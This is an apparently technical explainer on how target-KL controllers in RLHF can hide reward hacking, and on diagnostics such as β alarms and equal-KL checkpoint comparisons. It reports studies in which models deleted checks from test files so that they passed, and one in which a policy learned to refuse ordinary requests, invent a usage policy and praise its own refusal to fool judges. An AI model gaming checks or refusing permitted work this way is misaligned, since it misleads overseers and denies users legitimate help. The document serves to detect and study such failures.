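Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

A KL controller would not have caught the reversed reward sign. The optimal policy becomes proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β), and its KL divergence from ρ can still be at the target. If the log recorded rewards after the reversal, the score would rise too. An observer would see a rising score and terrible samples, and might blame the reward model.

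The reward model correctly gave those responses low scores, though, which the training code turned into high ones. Scoring some of the bad samples with the reward model outside the training code distinguishes this case from reward hacking. High scores mean that the policy has found text that the reward model overrates, while low scores mean that the objective is wrong.

### Two tests for the controller's part

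Besides the checks for particular faults above, two experiments test the controller directly. Both need an independent evaluator to rate samples from every run.

The first is to branch from a checkpoint saved just before the surge, restoring the policy and optimizer state, and continue with β held constant. The result depends on the constant chosen. In the simulated run, freezing β at 0.29 from update 77 holds the KL at 6 nats and prevents the surge. Freezing it at its value at update 77, about 0.03, takes the KL to about 24 nats by update 162, compared with 17 under the controller. The controller had already caused the problem by letting β fall so low, so the second branch would wrongly suggest that the controller was not the cause. The best choice is the β at which the run later settled. If it never settled, two or three constants are worth trying.

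The second test is to train on the recorded β sequence with new seeds, since the original seed should reproduce the original run. For each update, the code reads β from the original log or a replay and ignores the measured KL. Because β no longer responds to the KL, the test also avoids the closed-loop problem that spoils a regression of KL on β. It needs more than one new seed because runs with the same β can still end at quite different divergences. A few more seeds at a constant β provide the comparison.

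| Test | Outcome | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| β frozen at its resting value | The KL stays near target and quality holds up | β had fallen too low |
| | The KL stays near target, but the score rises and quality falls | Reward hacking |
| | The KL surges anyway | The optimizer, the advantages or a change in reward scale |
| New seeds on the recorded β | The surge recurs, but not at a constant β | The path that β took |
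| | The surge recurs at a constant β too | A cause common to all the runs, such as the optimizer or the reward |
| | The surge does not recur | Something particular to the original run, to which β was reacting |

The branch takes much less compute because it needs only the hundred or so updates around the surge, while the second test needs several runs from the start. Repeating a study's runs with a fixed β, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, shows whether the study's conclusions depend on having a controller, but it can't show what caused a surge in one particular run.

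## How can a controller hide reward hacking?

A working target-KL controller holds the KL divergence near its target whatever the policy is learning. The policy can stay 6 nats from the reference while it shifts from writing well to exploiting a flaw in the reward model. A flat KL curve is therefore evidence that the controller works, but it gives no information about what the policy has learned.

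### Friedman's thermostat

Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation since the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with a fairly good thermostat. Inflation stayed low even though the velocity of money (how often people spend each dollar) rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. The Federal Reserve offset the swing by letting the money supply grow by 3.2% a year while velocity rose and by 7.5% a year while it fell. As a result, the swing shows up clearly in the growth of the money supply, which the Federal Reserve was adjusting, but not in inflation.

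Nick Rowe, an economics blogger, turned the comparison into a general warning in a post that The American Prospect quotes at length. Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars, watching a skilled driver hold a constant speed on a hilly road. Because the speed stays the same while the pedal and the slope change, the passenger could conclude that neither affects it. Another blog, Information Transfer Economics (2017), objects that Rowe's argument is not logically valid. The dispute matters less for training runs, because nobody has to infer from a chart that the penalty exists. This section needs only the narrower point that a steady reading does not show the forces the controller is balancing.

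In a training run, the car's speed corresponds to the KL, the pedal to β, and the hill to the reward that the policy can gain by moving further from the reference. Rowe also describes an exception, a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the pedal on the floor. The 2019 controller has a similar limit. It can raise β by at most 2% per update, so an exploit that spreads quickly still pushes the KL above target for a while, which makes it easier to notice than gradual hacking.

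### The evidence moves to β

Once a run settles, β equals the marginal reward per nat at the target KL, so it rises when the policy finds a way to gain reward with less KL. To see how much, we can add a flaw to the reward model in the earlier Gaussian example, where scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the target is 6 nats. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses contain a trick unrelated to their quality, such as a flattering opening line, and the reward model adds 3 points to any response that contains it.

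With λ = 1/β, the optimal policy uses λ²/2 nats to improve quality, as before. It also multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(3λ), which uses further nats. The controller settles at the β for which the two amounts add up to 6:

| | Sound reward model, controller | Flawed reward model, controller | Flawed reward model, β fixed at 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| β | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
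| Responses with the trick | 1% | 87% | 99.7% |
| Average score | 3.46 | 4.79 | 6.46 |
| True quality | 3.46 | 2.17 | 3.46 |

Under the controller, the flaw raises the score by 38% and lowers the true quality by 37% at the same KL. Someone who saw only the score and the KL would think the flawed run was better. The only sign of trouble is β, which is 59% higher.

With β fixed, the KL would have been 10.6 nats instead of 6, which most people would notice. Quality would also have stayed at 3.46. The controller lowers it because the trick takes up 3.6 of the 6 nats, leaving only 2.4 for real improvement. (A real policy might find other flaws on the way to 10.6 nats, so this is not an argument for letting the KL rise.)

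The KL does rise slightly above target while β is climbing, since β depends on the sum of past errors. With K at 0.1, a 59% rise in β over 200 updates needs an average KL only 2.3% above target, or 6.14 nats instead of 6. That difference would be hard to see on a noisy chart.

### How much fits in the budget

A KL target leaves room for any behaviour that the reference policy already produces often enough. Suppose it produces some behaviour with probability p. The cheapest way for the policy to do so every time is to copy the reference policy's responses that have the behaviour and drop all the others. Each remaining response then becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL is ln(1/p). A policy that shows the behaviour in only a fraction q of its responses needs at least

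q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

| Rate in the reference policy | Nats to do it always | Nats to do it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 400 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

A target of 6 nats therefore allows a policy to show any behaviour with a reference rate above about 0.25% in every response, and a target of 10 nats allows the same for any behaviour above about 0.005%. Rarer behaviours can still become common. At 6 nats, a behaviour with a reference rate of one in 10,000 could appear in 72% of the policy's responses.

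Behaviours this rare are easy to miss beforehand. Someone who reads 200 responses from the reference policy has a 61% chance of never seeing a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.25%.

Training against learned reward models does spread habits of this kind, which need little KL divergence. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counselling and on creative writing. In the counselling run, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Even from a starting rate of one in a thousand, that increase needs a KL divergence of only 3.5 nats. In the writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, which needs 2.0 nats. Nearly all the stories came to contain the word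 "galactic".

None of these habits is harmful in a single response, but quality declined as they spread. On an outside counselling benchmark, the model's score peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.39, while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, over 90% of the counselling replies had at least one of 20 undesirable patterns, and the average reply had more than four.

Cheating on code tests can be just as easy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them rewrite both. The training reward depended on whether the test passed. The researchers used an exact check of the arithmetic only for evaluation.

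Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six were then first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, cheated in 85% of its sampled responses, almost always by removing the check from the test file. If the fine-tuned model initially cheated as often as its training data, reaching 85% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.3 nats from the fine-tuned model. From a starting rate of one in a thousand, the minimum is 5.4 nats, which is still under a 6-nat target.

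### Dilution by length

If the target is per token, a policy can also lower its measured KL by writing longer responses. Suppose the target is 0.02 nats per token and a typical 200-token response has a total log-ratio of 8 nats, or 0.04 per token, so the controller raises β. The policy then learns to add a 600-token closing summary, which the reference policy writes after 5% of its answers.

Always starting the summary adds ln 20, or 3 nats, to the KL. If the summary's wording is just as likely under both policies, the rest of it adds nothing. The total is now 11 nats over 800 tokens, or 0.014 per token. The policy has moved further from the reference, but its per-token KL is 31% under target, so the controller lowers β, which can halve in 34 updates. The weaker penalty then applies to the whole response, including the part with the exploit.

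A reward model that favours long answers encourages this even if the policy gains nothing from the lower β. In the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, responses became longer and more formulaic. Repetition dilutes the average especially well because repeated text is easy for language models to predict.

A whole-response target would reveal the padding, because the total rises from 8 to 11 nats. However, shorter answers leave more of the target available for reward hacking. If ordinary drift adds 0.02 nats per token, cutting responses from 400 tokens to 200 frees 4 nats. That is enough for a behaviour found in 1.8% of the reference model's responses to appear in all of the policy's responses. Plotting response length alongside per-token and whole-response KL makes either change visible.

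### Would a tighter limit prevent hacking?

A lower target shrinks the KL budget. There is good evidence that some KL penalty is better than none when the reward is a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each regularization method separately. They found that training without regularization usually improved only modestly on the fine-tuned model, while a KL penalty worked reasonably well.

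*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared fixed values of β with two sizes of reward model. As β shrank, overall performance dropped sharply with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up better with the 70-billion-parameter one, for which the best β was also lower. A weak penalty is apparently safer with a better reward model.

Other experiments found that a KL penalty gave almost no protection against reward hacking. Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 that the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar result with language models as judges. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a small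 judge that gave its score without reasoning first. The policy hacked the reward in a similar way at KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

Those weights may have been too low to test a tight limit, though. The training method, GRPO, divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If that standard deviation is about 1 point, a β of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 points per nat, so a trick that adds 4 points can offset the penalty on a KL of up to 40 nats. A 6-nat target would have restricted the policy much more. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a small constant β, but weaker evidence about target-KL controllers.

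#### The direction matters as well as the distance

Policies at the same KL can differ greatly in how well the reward model can judge their output. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a method called SignCert-PO. For each response, the method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip whether the response is rated above or below its group's average. Training then gives less weight to responses whose rating would flip with a small change, and can even reverse the ratings that flip most easily.

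The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and evaluated it with a larger gold reward model. With ordinary training, the reward model's agreement with the gold model fell towards 50%, or chance, as the KL grew. With SignCert-PO, agreement stayed near 60% and was higher than with ordinary training at every KL. At the same β of 0.01, the gold model scored the policy's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time with SignCert-PO and 21% with ordinary training.

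Ordinary training reached its best gold reward at a KL of about 100 nats and then declined. That is far above the KL targets used in 2019, so a controller with a 6-nat target would have avoided the decline but stopped well short of the peak. The penalty still mattered with the new method, since the gold reward collapsed under both forms of training when β was 0.001.

#### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a checker gives 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, β doesn't affect what share of the accepted answers are wrong, at least at the optimum. On any one prompt, the optimal policy raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the proportion of wrong answers among them stays the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline.

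Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. At a β of 0.5, the optimal policy is correct 57% of the time and gives a wrong but accepted answer 14% of the time. As β approaches zero, these rates approach 80% and 20%. Hacked answers make up a fifth of the accepted ones in every case, so a controller can change how many answers pass but not the share of them that are hacked.

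Real training differs from this baseline because all prompts share one set of parameters. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, because the model learned from the other 63 problems not to give it. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%.

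A stronger KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's mix of answers. That should help if training is spreading the hack, but hurts if training is suppressing the hack. In the same environment, a stronger penalty cancelled some of the suppression and lowered accuracy.

#### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit offers the least protection when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t² for large t, and the extreme scores are all mistakes. A policy that produces a response scoring above one million once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise copies the reference, raises the average score by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 nats. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, the divergence would be about 500 million nats.

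*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if the reward error has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL while being no more useful than the reference policy. The KL of such a policy would be far below any usual target, so a controller would respond by weakening the penalty. The open reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light tails, and a score confined to a range such as 0 to 9 cannot have this problem. For unbounded rewards, it is worth logging the highest scores in each batch as well as the average.

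### Using β as an alarm

The controller still leaves usable evidence in β. If the KL is steady and β keeps rising, the policy is gaining more reward per unit of KL, or something else has changed the β needed to hold the KL steady. Noise alone moves β only slightly. If each batch's relative error varies by about 10%, β could drift by about 10% over 100 updates with K at 0.1, and the feedback usually keeps the drift smaller, so a 59% rise is well outside the range expected from noise.

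With a PID controller, the same alarm needs a smoothed β or the integral term alone, since β can jump in a single batch.

A change in reward scale is the easiest false alarm to rule out. In the earlier example, doubling every score doubles the resting β from 0.29 to 0.58. Dividing β by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores corrects for this, provided each version of the model scores the same saved responses from the reference policy. After the doubling, the standard deviation is 2, so the corrected β is 0.58/2 = 0.29, the same as before. In the example with the trick, the standard deviation is only 1.04, so the corrected β is 0.44, which is still high enough to raise the alarm.

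β also climbs while it recovers from an early fall, as in the simulated run that overshot to 17 nats. In that case the KL has recently been well above target, so it makes sense to use the alarm only after the first swings have died down. A switch to prompts whose responses vary more in score can raise β as well. Scoring the reference policy's responses to the new prompts would reveal that.

Reward hacking is hardest to distinguish from genuine progress. If the trick in the example were a useful habit that really made responses 3 points better, the score, the KL and β would all be the same, so it is impossible to tell the two cases apart from those three numbers alone.

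| Change during the run | β | β after dividing by the spread of saved scores | Independent score at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy learns a trick that the reward model overrates | rises | rises | falls |
| The policy learns a useful habit | rises | rises | rises |
| A new reward model doubles every score | rises | stays the same | stays the same |
| β recovers from an early fall | rises | rises | changes little |
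| Padding dilutes a per-token KL | falls | falls | usually falls |

A falling β doesn't guarantee safety either. Besides dilution, β can fall because the score has reached its maximum. In the judge experiments by Liu and colleagues, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judges they trained against. Once every response scores 9, moving further can't raise the policy's score, so the penalty pulls the policy back and a target-KL controller would start lowering β. The warning sign, a rising β, would then have appeared only while the score was climbing, so the whole history of β matters more than its final value.

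### Comparing checkpoints at equal KL

Researchers can expose hidden reward hacking by choosing checkpoints from different stages of a run that have similar KL, then having an independent evaluator score their responses. The controller makes such checkpoints much easier to find, because it keeps KL close to the target at nearly every checkpoint after the initial swings. In a run with a constant β, later checkpoints have usually moved further from the reference, so a drop in quality could come from the extra distance.

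1. Choose several checkpoints from the settled part of the run.
2. Have each one answer the same 1,000 or so held-out prompts, using plain sampling.
3. Measure each checkpoint's KL per whole response from the original reference policy, because a reference reset or a restart may have replaced the one in the log.
4. Score all the responses with the training reward and with the independent evaluator.
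5. Compare only checkpoints with closely matching KL.

With 1,000 responses, the KL estimate in the sound Gaussian example has a standard error of about 0.11 nats, precise enough for matching at 6 nats. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a 5-point drop would be detectable.

If the training score rises while the independent score falls, the policy is probably hacking the reward. In the earlier example, the training score would rise from 3.46 to 4.79 while the independent score fell from 3.46 to 2.17. If both scores rise, the policy has probably learned something useful.

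Right-or-wrong rewards also require computing each prompt's share of accepted answers that are wrong before averaging across prompts. Li and colleagues show that the pooled share can rise even when every prompt's share stays constant, because training raises the number of accepted answers more on some prompts than on others. In their environment, this effect alone added 5.7 percentage points to the pooled share.

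#### Choosing an evaluator that the policy has not learned to fool

An evaluator that shares the reward model's preferences will share its mistakes. Ivison and colleagues used reward models that had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and one of their benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, used GPT-4 as its judge. Choosing a model by that benchmark alone would have selected the most over-optimized one. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β, where the policy's mathematics scores had dropped considerably. In a longer run, they kept improving through three passes over the data, while the model's ability to follow precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass.

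Baldo and colleagues repeated their counselling evaluation with judges from three different developers. All three gave the final model a lower score than its best earlier checkpoint, so the decline is less likely to be due to one judge's quirks. An exact check is better than any judge when one exists, as in the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues.

Using a stronger judge does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against small judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge's scores rose along with the training reward, which would normally count as success. But the best-scoring Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, and the Llama policy scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of Gemini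 2.5. The researchers discovered the strategy by reading the responses, and found it in all 100 that they inspected.
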